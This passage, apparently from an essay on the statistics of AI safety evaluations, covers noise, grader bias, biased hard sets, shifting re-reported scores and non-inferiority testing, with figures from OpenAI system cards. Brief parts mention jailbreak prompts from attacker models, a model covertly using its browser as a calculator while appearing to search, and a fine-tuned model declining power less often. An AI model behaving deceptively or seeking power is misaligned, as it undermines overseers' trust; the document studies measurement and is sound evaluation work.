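Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of failures. The logarithm of $k_1$ has a variance of about $1/k_1$, and the same holds for $k_2$. The variance of the difference between the two logarithms is the sum of their variances, about $1/k$. Dividing by $\ln 2$ expresses the result in doublings, so a half-width of 1 means that chance could easily make one rate look twice the other. The band narrows as $k$ grows, which gives the funnel its shape.

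A 40% fall leaves 0.6 of the original rate, which is −0.74 on a base-2 log scale. This lies on the edge of the funnel when $k$ is about 10, for example with 28 failures against 17. At a failure rate of 0.03%, collecting 28 failures takes over 90,000 conversations for each model.

The formula is an approximation, and Fisher's test is stricter. A split of 28 to 17 has an exact p-value of about 0.14, which would not have passed. To pass, a 40% fall would need about 32 failures against 19, or about 107,000 conversations per model. At the usual 5% level, it would need about 44 against 26, or nearly 150,000 conversations per model. OpenAI did find the change significant, so it presumably used at least about 100,000 conversations per model, allowing for rounding in the published rates.

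If the counts were close to that minimum, the 90% interval for the reduction would run from about 4% to 63%. Results that only just reach significance also tend to overstate the true change, because a less lucky sample would have missed the threshold. The mental health result is decent evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol fails less often than GPT-5.5, but poor evidence that the reduction is 40%. The estimated improvement is about one fewer failure per 10,000 turns.

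### Comparing GPT-5.5 with itself

OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5's simulated failure rates with its failure rates in real traffic. This is a null comparison, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the simulation differs. OpenAI divided the larger rate by the smaller in each category, so a perfect match would be 1. The median ratio was 1.2, which OpenAI calls the resampling error.

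Chance alone would produce a median error factor of 1.2 if each category had about 27 failures in each sample, so an error of that size doesn't by itself show that the simulation is biased. OpenAI found that the larger errors were mostly in the rarest categories and were mostly consistent with noise. The funnel predicts this pattern, since chance can easily make the rates differ by a factor of 2.8 with 5 failures in each sample, but only by about 1.3 with 100. The check is weak for the rarest failures because the funnel is so wide there that a simulation could double the true rate and stay inside it.

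OpenAI notes that its funnel doesn't use the pairing between the original and simulated replies, and that using it made no meaningful difference. That would make sense if the same conversation rarely produced a failure twice. Pairing could still matter when comparing two models. If both models failed in 10 of the same conversations in the 28-to-17 example, the paired test would compare the remaining failures, 18 and 7, and the p-value would be 0.04 instead of 0.14.

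A forecast can be wrong even when resampling error is low, because people may bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues measured resampling error for GPT-5.4 by comparing its real traffic with a simulation based on its own conversations. They measured the effect of the change in conversations by comparing that simulation with one based on GPT-5.2's conversations. The largest errors came mainly from the simulation, while the change in conversations never caused more than about a 2.5-fold error. In the worst case, they forecast that "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2.

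A closer null comparison for the mental health claim would be to simulate GPT-5.5 twice and run Fisher's test on the two sets of replies. Repeating this many times would show how often the pipeline reports a significant change when the model is the same.

### When the count is zero

A test that finds no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the solution of

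$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. With 500 conversations and no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. With 100,000, it could be 3 per 100,000.

In the March 2026 table, for example, OpenAI's estimate for extremism was 100.0000% for GPT-5.2 and 99.9991% for GPT-5.4. The drop may not reflect a new problem. If GPT-5.2's perfect score came from about 55,400 conversations, its true failure rate could have been as high as 5.4 per 100,000, six times the rate estimated for GPT-5.4.

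Finding a kind of failure that nobody has defined yet takes more data than checking for a known one, because someone has to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000 turns. At that rate they would expect 20 cases and would see fewer than ten only about 0.5% of the time. The rule of three would have given 0.4 per 100,000, but only for a failure that the audit would catch from a single case.

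### An audit of 20,000 conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of published safety tests with an audit of real use. The researchers studied Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. Four of the six work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes it.

Ash's test results depended heavily on the prompts. It gave harmful replies to 0.4% of requests about self-harm and suicide from one set, and to 10% when the user added that the material was for a presentation. On another set it directly answered 11% of questions about suicide, but not all of those answers were failures, because some of the questions were harmless, such as which state has the highest suicide rate. GPT-5 gave safe replies to all 2,000 requests in the self-harm part of SimpleSafetyTests, which were 20 prompts repeated 100 times each. By the rule of three, the upper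 limit on the failure rate for those prompts is 0.15%. If the 20 prompts are treated as a sample of similar ones, the upper limit on the share that would reliably fail is about 14%.

For the audit, Stamatis and colleagues sampled 20,000 real conversations from users who had consented. A language model judged each one four times for signs of suicide or self-harm risk. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had missed:

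| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's verdicts needed to flag one | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists among the rest | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and in one of them the user's last message was only the letters "SH". Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.015% of all conversations, far below the rates on the tests. With only three failures, the 95% interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.044%.

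The audit and the tests aren't directly comparable. Most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to do with self-harm, while the tests consisted mostly of dangerous requests. The failure rate is 0.38% among the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, and 0.56% after removing those that the psychologists found harmless, which leaves at most 536 with a real risk. The audit also covered the whole product, including the classifier and its crisis banner, while the tests covered only the model. It counted a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, regardless of the quality of the rest of the replies.

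The audit found no suicide cases without crisis resources. By the rule of three, the true rate of such cases could still be as high as 0.015% of all conversations. The upper limit is at least 0.56% of conversations with a suicide risk, and higher if many of the 536 conversations involved only self-harm.

Even these limits assume that the judge and the classifier together missed nothing, since nobody read the other 19,200 conversations, so Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound. Having psychologists read a random sample of the unflagged conversations would help, but only to a limited degree. If they read 1,000 and found no missed cases, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be 0.3%, or about 58 missed cases among the 19,200.

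## Shifts that repeated runs do not remove

Repeated runs average out random noise but not bias, an error that pushes the score in the same direction every time. If one run has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the test reads $b$ points too high or too low, an average of K runs is typically off by

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}}$$

In the earlier example with 200 prompts, $\sigma$ was 1.6 points. If the grader also made scores five points too low, the typical error would be 5.2 points for one run and 5.0 points for the average of a hundred. The hundred scores would be close together, and a tester who looked only at their spread would think the test was accurate.

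Comparing two models removes a bias only if it affects both equally. Otherwise the measured gap is the true gap plus the difference in bias between the models, and a paired test can't separate the true gap from that difference.

### Prompts chosen because an older model failed

OpenAI built its hard sets around cases where its existing models had fallen short. Suppose a tester does the same with 1,000 candidate conversations. The current model always answers 700 of them safely and answers each of the other 300 safely 70% of the time. In one run it fails about 90, and the tester keeps those as the hard set, so the model's score on the set for that run is zero. If the tester runs the same model on the set again, it passes about 63 of the 90, because each conversation still has a 70% chance of a safe answer. The score rises by about 70 points without any change to the model.

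This is regression to the mean: an extreme result is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next try. The size of the effect follows from quantities that a tester can measure with a few repeated runs. A prompt that the model answers safely with probability $p_i$ enters the hard set with probability $1-p_i$ and then passes the rerun with probability $p_i$. The expected share of passes on the rerun is therefore

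$$\frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{\text{average of } (1-p_i)} = \frac{W}{1-p}$$

where $W$ is the within-prompt variance from the section on run-to-run noise. For the model in that section, which scored 80% with $W = 0.05$, a rerun would pass 25% of the prompts that it had failed once.

Running the old model again on the finished set removes this error. OpenAI ran its new mental health set retrospectively on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant, so the score of 0.273 should already include any lucky passes. But a rerun doesn't help if the two models have different weak points. Suppose that, of the 1,000 conversations:

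- both models answer 300 safely 70% of the time;
- the old model always fails 30 that the new one always passes;
- the new model always fails another 30 that the old one always passes;
- both always pass the remaining 640.

Each model would pass 88% of the full collection. If the tester builds the hard set from one run of the old model, it will contain about 90 of the uncertain conversations and all 30 of the old model's weak points:

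| | All 1,000 conversations | The 120 in the hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, run used to choose the set | 88% | 0% |
| Old model, rerun | 88% | 52.5% |
| New model | 88% | 77.5% |

The new model leads by 25 points, and McNemar's test would typically give a p-value below 0.001, although the models are equally safe. The set could not have included the new model's own 30 weak points.

There is some sign of this in OpenAI's results from October 2025. OpenAI compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on hard tests and also estimated how much failures had fallen in real traffic:

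| | Failures on the hard test | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |

OpenAI had just created its mental health and emotional reliance tests, and both show what looks like a larger improvement than in real traffic. It had tested for self-harm for longer, and the test and traffic estimates for that category are close. This pattern would be expected if the new tests targeted the August model's weak points, but the update may instead have helped more with hard conversations than with ordinary ones.

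OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It tested GPT-6 Astra on prompts from attacker models that it had told to break past GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI said was expected because of how the prompts were produced. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which reduces the risk that Astra had learned to resist that attacker. However, the prompts presumably still targeted the older models.

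The tester can check this by getting new answers from both models on conversations that neither helped to select. Most such conversations are easy, though. In the example, each model would fail only 12% of them, so the tester would need more conversations to find a difference. The tester can keep the test hard by choosing conversations that a third model failed, as long as that model isn't much more like one of the two than the other. An earlier release from the same company would be a poor choice.

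### Graders that repeat their mistakes

Besides changing its verdicts between runs, a grader can be consistently wrong. In OpenAI's April 2026 card, for example, the grader wrongly marked permitted translations as failures, which lowered GPT-5.5's hate score to 0.868.

In July OpenAI published a hate score of 1.000 for GPT-5.5. That fits the explanation if all of the model's earlier failures were translations and OpenAI had since corrected the grader or removed the requests. But the three older models had the same hate scores as in April. Some of their failures may also have been translations, in which case the July table compares them unfairly with GPT-5.5.

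Let $f$ be the share of acceptable replies that the grader wrongly fails, and $m$ the share of bad replies that it wrongly passes. A model with a true pass rate of $p$ will on average score

$$S = p(1-f) + (1-p)m$$

If $f$ and $m$ are the same for two models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $1-f-m$, so it is smaller than the true gap, but the better model still scores higher. If either rate differs between the models, the grader can create a gap that doesn't exist. Suppose both models have a true pass rate of 95% and the grader wrongly passes 10% of the bad replies from each. If it wrongly fails 2% of one model's acceptable replies and 8% of the other's, because the second model translates more willingly, the scores will be 93.6% and 87.9%.

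A grader error may have lowered OpenAI's scores on self-harm requests that included an image. In November 2025 GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.936 on them, against 0.976 for GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI called this a regression that it was working to improve. GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.941 in December. OpenAI then read the failures, found that the grader had flagged acceptable replies, and planned to fix it later, according to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI published scores of 0.987 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.997 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. It didn't say whether it had fixed the grader, but if a fix explains the rise, most of the failures counted in November and December were grader errors.

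In both cases OpenAI looked into failures, and rereading only failures can never lower a score. Testers have more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a good one, so they are more likely to find grader errors that lower a score than errors that raise it.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error. For its October 2025 mental health work, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies, and they agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. VERA-MH's clinicians had an agreement of 0.77, but that is on a scale where 0 means chance agreement, so the figures can't be compared directly. If OpenAI's clinicians had called half the replies undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and their figures would correspond to about 0.42 to 0.54 on VERA-MH's scale.

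When experts disagree this often, a grader that matches one careful clinician can still seem too strict or too lenient to another. Suppose two clinicians disagree on 25% of replies, with the stricter one rejecting 20% that the other accepts and accepting 5% that the other rejects. Their scores for the same model will differ by 15 points. A company could cause a similar shift by rewriting its grader's instructions after consulting different experts, even if neither version is clearly wrong.

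To check a grader, people should judge a random sample of passes and failures from both models, without knowing which model wrote each reply. The sample should include passes because they usually make up most of the score. If the reviewers read 100 passes and agree with all of them, up to about 3% of all passes could still be mistakes, by the rule of three. At least two clinicians should judge each mental health reply, so that the tester can tell a grader error from a case on which clinicians disagree.

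### Categories that change meaning

OpenAI first merged harassment into hate in the May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, and did the same in the table for its Thinking models in July. The merged score should be a weighted average of the hate and harassment scores. In April, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.943 on hate and 0.790 on harassment, so a merged set with equal numbers of each would give about 0.87. The July table gives 0.943, the same as the April hate score. GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking also kept their old hate scores to three digits, so the older models' figures apparently include no harassment conversations.

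GPT-5.5 failed about 18% of the harassment conversations in April but scored 1.000 on the merged category in July. It seems unlikely that the model stopped failing all of those conversations within three months, so the merged set probably leaves them out or grades them differently. The July hate row therefore doesn't continue the published harassment trend for the Thinking models, which ends in April 2026.

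A weighted average can also reveal unannounced changes. In November 2025 OpenAI published separate self-harm scores for conversations about intent and requests for instructions. In December it published a single self-harm score. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the new score of 0.925 lies between the old ones, 0.909 and 0.950. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the new score of 0.937 is below both old ones, 0.958 and 0.950. A weighted average of two scores can't be lower than both, so something else must have changed, even if it was only a new run.

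The safe completion rate, which replaced not_unsafe in OpenAI's September 2026 card, also counts the model's actions. Suppose a user asks a model with access to email to send a former partner forty angry messages, and the model sends them and then writes a polite summary. The summary alone might pass under the old definition, but sending the messages should make the response fail under the new one. The change matters less for conversations where the model can only write text. OpenAI doesn't say how many of its harassment conversations involve actions.

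Sometimes a category's name changes but the evaluation does not, as OpenAI says happened when it renamed "violence" to "gore". A tester can check whether a change in definition affected the scores by scoring the same saved replies under both definitions. Because the replies are identical, any difference comes from the definition. When a developer merges categories, the simplest safeguard is to keep publishing their separate scores for a few releases.

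### Older models' scores that move

OpenAI prints the scores of earlier models beside those of each new one. These re-reported scores often differ from the originals. On October 27 and November 12, 2025, it published scores for the same two versions of GPT-5 Instant (OpenAI gives the first set and OpenAI the second):

| Test and model version | October 27 | November 12 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
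| Emotional reliance, August version | 0.507 | 0.688 | +18.1 points |
| Emotional reliance, October version | 0.976 | 0.986 | +1.0 |
| Mental health, August version | 0.273 | 0.251 | −2.2 |
| Mental health, October version | 0.926 | 0.944 | +1.8 |

The mental health changes could be noise, but the 18-point rise in emotional reliance is too large to be. OpenAI said that each set held more than 1,000 conversations. Even if November's set had held only 150, all of them new, the rise would be more than four standard errors. The August version's name refers to a fixed date, so the most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the conversations or the grader rather than the model. It had warned in October that the new tests "may evolve over time".

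A reader can't correct for this by adding 18 points to every October score, because the October version was already close to the maximum and gained only one point. A test change affects each model differently, depending on which conversations the model used to fail.

The harassment scores moved less:

| Model | November 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
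| GPT-5.2 Thinking | | 0.859 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | | 0.790 | 0.790 |

Both older models' scores fell by four to five points between December and March. If the set held about 350 conversations and was as noisy as the worked example, the difference between two runs of the same model would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Each fall is at least 2.5 times that, and two models falling together is less likely to be due to chance than one falling alone. With a much smaller set, noise could explain both falls.

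The prompts probably changed around then. The extremism scores from November and December fit a set of 90 conversations, while those published between April and July 2026 fit a set of 53. These sizes are again guesses from rounded decimals. They don't show that OpenAI changed the harassment set too, but they make that more plausible.

The model can change as well. OpenAI states that its comparison values come from the latest versions of the older models, and results on HealthBench, its test of health conversations, suggest that one of them had changed. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's answers averaged 3,311 characters in March and 2,275 in April, a drop of about 31%, while GPT-5.2's average barely moved. Changing the grader would not affect the length of the answers. OpenAI had updated its implementation of HealthBench, which might have affected the two models differently, but a new snapshot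 or a different setting would also explain the drop.

Between April and July, GPT-5.5's scores on the simulated-user tests fell from 0.981 to 0.820 for mental health, from 0.981 to 0.915 for emotional reliance and from 0.937 to 0.868 for self-harm. OpenAI doesn't explain the falls, but it warns that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores outside the July table are generally not comparable with those in it.

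### Scores that were probably copied

The last two columns of the harassment table are identical to three digits for all three models. Between the March and April cards, the scores for GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking changed in seven of the nine categories. The only other category that stayed the same was extremism, where both models scored a perfect 1.000. OpenAI doesn't say which scores it reran, but it probably copied the harassment scores from the March card instead of running the test again.

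Such a match would rarely arise by chance. If a rerun on 350 conversations changed the verdict on 35 of them, the changes would cancel exactly about one time in 15, so the chance of this happening for both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 would be less than 1%. The simulated-user scores are stronger evidence because all nine scores for the three older models are the same in March, April and July, although a new run would produce new conversations each time.

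Copying old scores saves money and is reasonable if nothing else has changed. But the new model's score may then come from a newer version of the test than the scores beside it. In the July mental health row, GPT-5.4 has 0.985, apparently from March, and GPT-5.5 has 0.820 from a later run, so part of the gap may come from changes to the test.

The violence row in the March card may mix two versions of the prompt set. The scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (0.855 and 0.909) fit a set of 55 conversations, while GPT-5.4's score (0.831) fits a set of 65. In April, all the scores in that row fit a set of 65.

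A significance test doesn't protect against these shifts. In March OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement on nonviolent illicit behaviour, a category for requests about things like fraud, from 0.923 for GPT-5.2 to 1.000 for GPT-5.4. In April OpenAI reported 0.993 for GPT-5.2, which removed most of the improvement. The reported score for GPT-5.1 Thinking rose from 0.837 to 0.990 at the same time. The March result may have been correct for the test as it was then.

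### Separating a changed test from a changed model

Re-reported scores can give a misleading estimate of run-to-run noise. A re-reported score may come from a different snapshot, prompt set or grader, which would make the noise look too large. The harassment scores therefore don't establish that run-to-run noise is about four points. Scores copied from an earlier report don't change at all, so using them would make the test look as if it had no noise.

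Repeating the new test many times doesn't help either, because every repeat uses the new version. A tester who has to change a test between releases can measure the effect of the change with a bridge between the two versions:

1. Run the old model's frozen snapshot on the old version of the test. The score should fall within the usual run-to-run range of the original. If it doesn't, something has changed that nobody recorded.
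2. Grade the saved answers from step 1 with the new grader. The difference is the effect of the grader.
3. Run the old model on the new version of the test, with the new prompts and the new grader. The difference from step 2 is the effect of the new prompts, plus some noise.
4. Run the new model on the new version, with the same settings and in the same week, and compare it with step 3 prompt by prompt.

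Suppose the old model scores 80% in step 1, 76% in step 2 and 74% in step 3, and the new model scores 77% in step 4. The new model looks three points worse than the old model's published 80%, but it is three points better than the 74% the old model scored on the same test. Each step has its own noise, so separating effects of a few points takes several runs at each step.

The bridge requires the old snapshot, which companies eventually retire. If only the old answers remain, the tester can still do step 2, so it is worth saving every answer along with the versions of the prompts, grader and settings used. This record also helps with mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the evaluation. Rerunning the test with the same configuration would have reproduced the wrong scores.

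## Deciding what to do about a drop that is not significant

A new model may score slightly lower than the old one on the same test without the drop being statistically significant. Such a drop may be noise, which is how OpenAI described one in harassment in its GPT-5 card, but it may also be a real drop that the test is too small to detect.

### What a non-significant drop leaves open

Suppose an old model answers 81% of 500 harassment prompts safely and its successor answers 79% of 500. A tester who has only these two scores has to use the unpaired formula, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a p-value of 0.43. The 95% interval for the change runs from −7.0 to +3.0 points, so the new model could be five points worse, or slightly better. Because the interval is centered on −2, a real drop of four points would explain the result just as well as no change.

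The test could also easily have missed a real drop. With 500 prompts per model, it would detect a real five-point drop about 49% of the time and a real two-point drop about 12% of the time. If a company counted every non-significant result as a pass, it could pass more easily by testing less, because a test with 100 prompts per model would miss a real five-point drop 86% of the time.

*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) has a good example of careful wording. It examines whether extra reference material worsens models' answers to unrelated questions. In the riskiest group, 40 pairs of answers graded from 0 to 5, the average change was −0.23, with an interval from −0.63 to +0.05. The paper describes its results on these questions as "no regression detected, equivalence not established".

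### Non-inferiority and equivalence tests

Drug regulators often need to know whether a new drug is nearly as good as an existing one, and they use a non-inferiority test to find out. An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that nothing has changed, whereas a non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new drug is worse by at least some margin $M$, which the data have to rule out. A small trial will therefore usually fail to show that the drug is acceptable, while under an ordinary test it would usually fail to show a problem.

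For two models, let $\hat\Delta$ be the new score minus the old one. The new model passes if

$$\hat\Delta - 1.96 \times \text{SE} > -M$$

The whole 95% interval has to lie above $-M$. The FDA's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses this rule, as does the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). A model that was truly worse by exactly the margin $M$ would pass only 2.5% of the time.

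An equivalence test requires the interval to lie between $-M$ and $+M$, so it also rules out a large improvement. This suits a company checking whether a cheaper way of running a model leaves its answers unchanged. For a safety score, non-inferiority is usually the better test, since an improvement is welcome. Some researchers use a 90% interval for equivalence, which makes the test easier to pass than with the 95% interval that the European guideline requires.

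With a five-point margin, the model that scored 79% fails the non-inferiority test, because its interval reaches −7.0. That doesn't show an unacceptable drop, since the interval also includes zero. More prompts or a paired comparison could settle the question. The table assumes that the observed drop stays at two points:

| Design | 95% interval for the change | Five-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts per model, unpaired | −7.0 to +3.0 | Fails |
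| 500 prompts, paired, correlation 0.5 | −5.5 to +1.5 | Fails |
| 500 prompts, paired, correlation 0.65 | −4.9 to +0.9 | Passes narrowly |
| 1,500 prompts per model, unpaired | −4.9 to +0.9 | Passes narrowly |
| 500 prompts, paired, five runs each | −3.5 to −0.5 | Passes |

The last row uses the variances from the earlier paired example. Its interval lies entirely below zero, so the drop is statistically significant, but it is smaller than the margin the company had said it could accept. The drop in the first row is not significant but may be unacceptable.

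An unchanged model can also fail by chance, so the test needs enough prompts to make that unlikely. For an unchanged model scoring 81% to have an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin, the test needs about 970 prompts per model if the results are unpaired, or 480 if they are paired with a correlation of 0.5. A two-point margin needs about 6,000 unpaired or 3,000 paired. Small categories may therefore never pass. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, had about 100 items for each model and language, and many of these groups failed a five-point equivalence test because they were too small. For those groups, the paper reports the observed differences instead of a verdict.

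In a simulated-user test, the standard error has to account for replies that come from the same conversation. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for this kind of clustered data.

### Who should set the margin

The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so statistics alone can't set it. The FDA gives the example of reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Past trials showed that an older drug, streptokinase, reduced deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with 2.1 at the lower end of the confidence interval. The FDA required a new drug to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, which gave a margin of 1.05 points.

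AI developers have no comparable figure, because nobody knows how many more people are harmed when a score drops five points on a hard test set. The European guideline says a margin should draw on knowledge of the disease and on patients' experiences, and it recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. For a mental health score, that would mean clinicians and people who have lived through psychosis or mania. The team that wants to release the model should not choose the margin alone, because a wider margin makes release easier.

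The effect of a five-point drop also depends on the starting score. A drop from 81% to 76% increases failures by about a quarter, from 19% to 24%, while a drop from 99% to 94% multiplies them by six, from 1% to 6%. For high scores it makes more sense to set a limit on the ratio of the new failure rate to the old one than on the drop in points.

The developer also has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer in the example could look at the interval and choose a seven-point margin, which the model would just pass. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changing a model's internal signals, adopted a seven-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper labels the analysis exploratory. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed a two-point margin before its first comparison and kept it for later ones. It can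 still be useful to publish the smallest margin that a comparison would pass, as *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) does, as long as it doesn't replace the one chosen beforehand.

The European guideline also rejects an "arbitrary achievable margin" chosen because a large enough trial isn't feasible. The honest course is to admit that the trial can't show what it set out to show. The guideline doesn't let a company justify a wider margin by assuming that the new drug has other advantages, but the FDA may allow one if the drug has been shown to have an important advantage. A developer might similarly argue that a better coding model can be a little worse on harassment, but the people who benefit from the coding are often not the people who receive the harassing messages.

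Small drops can also add up if each release is compared only with the one before. Four releases could each lose three points and pass a test with a five-point margin, leaving the score 12 points lower. Comparing every release with a fixed older snapshot as well would reveal the total drop.

### The cost of each mistake

A missed decline can expose many users to harmful replies before anyone notices, and some of the harm may be irreversible. A false alarm usually costs some computing, some reading of transcripts and a delay. Let $L$ be the cost of missing a real decline and $F$ the cost of a false alarm. Investigating is worthwhile if the probability of a real decline is above

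$$\frac{F}{F+L}$$

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for further testing is a 1/11 chance of a real drop, or about 9%. In the example, a tester with no prior reason to expect any particular change would put the chance of a drop of at least five points at about 12%, so further testing would be worthwhile even though the p-value is 0.43. A less strict significance level has a similar effect. A one-sided test at the 10% level would detect a real five-point drop about 74% of the time instead of 49%, but it would also give a false alarm for one unchanged model in ten.

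But a gate that counts every drop as a regression would be unworkable. An unchanged model has roughly an even chance of scoring lower than before in any category, so with nine independent categories, at least one score would fall 99.8% of the time. If the gate instead required a pass on the five-point margin in all nine, with 500 unpaired prompts each, an unchanged model would pass only about 0.3% of the time. Giving it a 90% chance of passing would take about 1,100 paired prompts per category.

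Delay can also harm users. OpenAI's October 2025 update greatly improved the score on its hard mental health set. If a release gate had blocked the update because of a two-point dip in another category, people with signs of psychosis would have kept talking to the older model. Frequent false alarms also take up time that clinicians could spend reading more worrying replies, and may push developers to raise scores by training models to refuse more.

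The best response to both problems is probably to test more when a result is unclear, and to block a release only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable drop or when further testing can't rule one out in a category with severe harms.

### Testing many categories together

If nothing has changed, nine independent categories tested at the 5% level have a $1 - 0.95^9$, or 37%, chance of producing at least one false alarm. With eleven categories at the 10% level, the threshold that OpenAI used for GPT-5.6 Sol, the expected number of false alarms is 1.1. In a two-sided test, about half of these would look like improvements.

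The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With nine tests, a category needs a p-value below 0.0056, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. A false-discovery-rate correction is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. The usual version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, works as follows:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
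2. Compare the $k$-th smallest with $0.05 \times k/m$.
3. Find the largest $k$ that is within its limit, and flag that category and all those with smaller p-values.

In an invented case with nine categories, four have p-values below 0.05:

| Category | p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.004 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged (limit 0.0056) |
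| Hate | 0.009 | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged (limit 0.0111) |
| Mental health | 0.015 | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged (limit 0.0167) |
| Harassment | 0.030 | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged (limit 0.0222) |
| Five others | 0.12 or more | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |

Harassment is no longer significant after either correction, although the evidence for its decline is the same as before. The corrections make false alarms rarer, but they also make real declines harder to detect. With 500 unpaired prompts, a Bonferroni correction for nine categories lowers the chance of detecting a real five-point drop from 49% to 20%. If the developer added 20 easy categories, the chance would fall to 11%, so a developer could hide a decline in harassment by testing more categories.

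In a non-inferiority or equivalence test, correcting for multiple comparisons makes it harder to claim that a model is acceptable. *PRISM* divided its 5% level among five equivalence claims and so used 98% intervals. A company that requires every category to pass its own test doesn't need a correction to claim that none fell by more than its margin, because a model that fell by more than the margin in one category would pass that category's test at most 2.5% of the time.

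One reasonable compromise is to name the most harmful categories before the test and check each without a correction. The false-discovery-rate method can then help decide which of the other categories to look at first.

### Checking that the test can detect a drop

Careless measurement tends to hide a real difference in an ordinary significance test, and in a non-inferiority test it can make a worse model pass. The FDA warns that "sloppiness" in non-inferiority trials biases them towards a finding of non-inferiority. Suppose a new model is eight points worse, but the grader wrongly passes 40% of bad replies from both models. The measured drop will be only 4.8 points, which is inside a five-point margin. A saturated test can hide a decline in the same way. A tester therefore needs evidence that the test would detect a worse model.

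*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes checking a test with a null comparison, which should show no difference, and a positive control, a model known to be worse, which should score lower. Before the main run, Kaplan set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. One null comparison on Llama 3.1 8B gave a difference of −0.14, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.01. This was statistically significant but inside the margin, and Kaplan could not find the cause.

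Some of the results don't support his conclusion that a model compressed to 4 bits is indistinguishable from the original to within 0.3 points in every subject area. On Chinese prose, the interval ran from −0.42 to +0.10 for Qwen2.5 and from −0.47 to +0.22 for Llama, so a loss larger than 0.3 points was still possible for both models.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) applied the method to safety-related behaviour. Kaplan tested whether two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, declined extra power or resources, accepted human oversight and refused harmful requests. The first two areas had 30 questions each, in six wordings, and the third had 35 requests. Another model classified the replies, and he calculated intervals by resampling whole questions.

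For the null test, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On the questions about power and resources, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. For the positive control, Kaplan trained Qwen further on 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers. The resulting model declined extra power or resources 12 points less often (95% interval 8 to 17) than a copy trained on correct answers.

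The smallest drift the test could reliably detect on these questions was about three points for Qwen with reasoning, but 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. For harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so finding no drift in refusals would have been very weak evidence that refusals had not changed.

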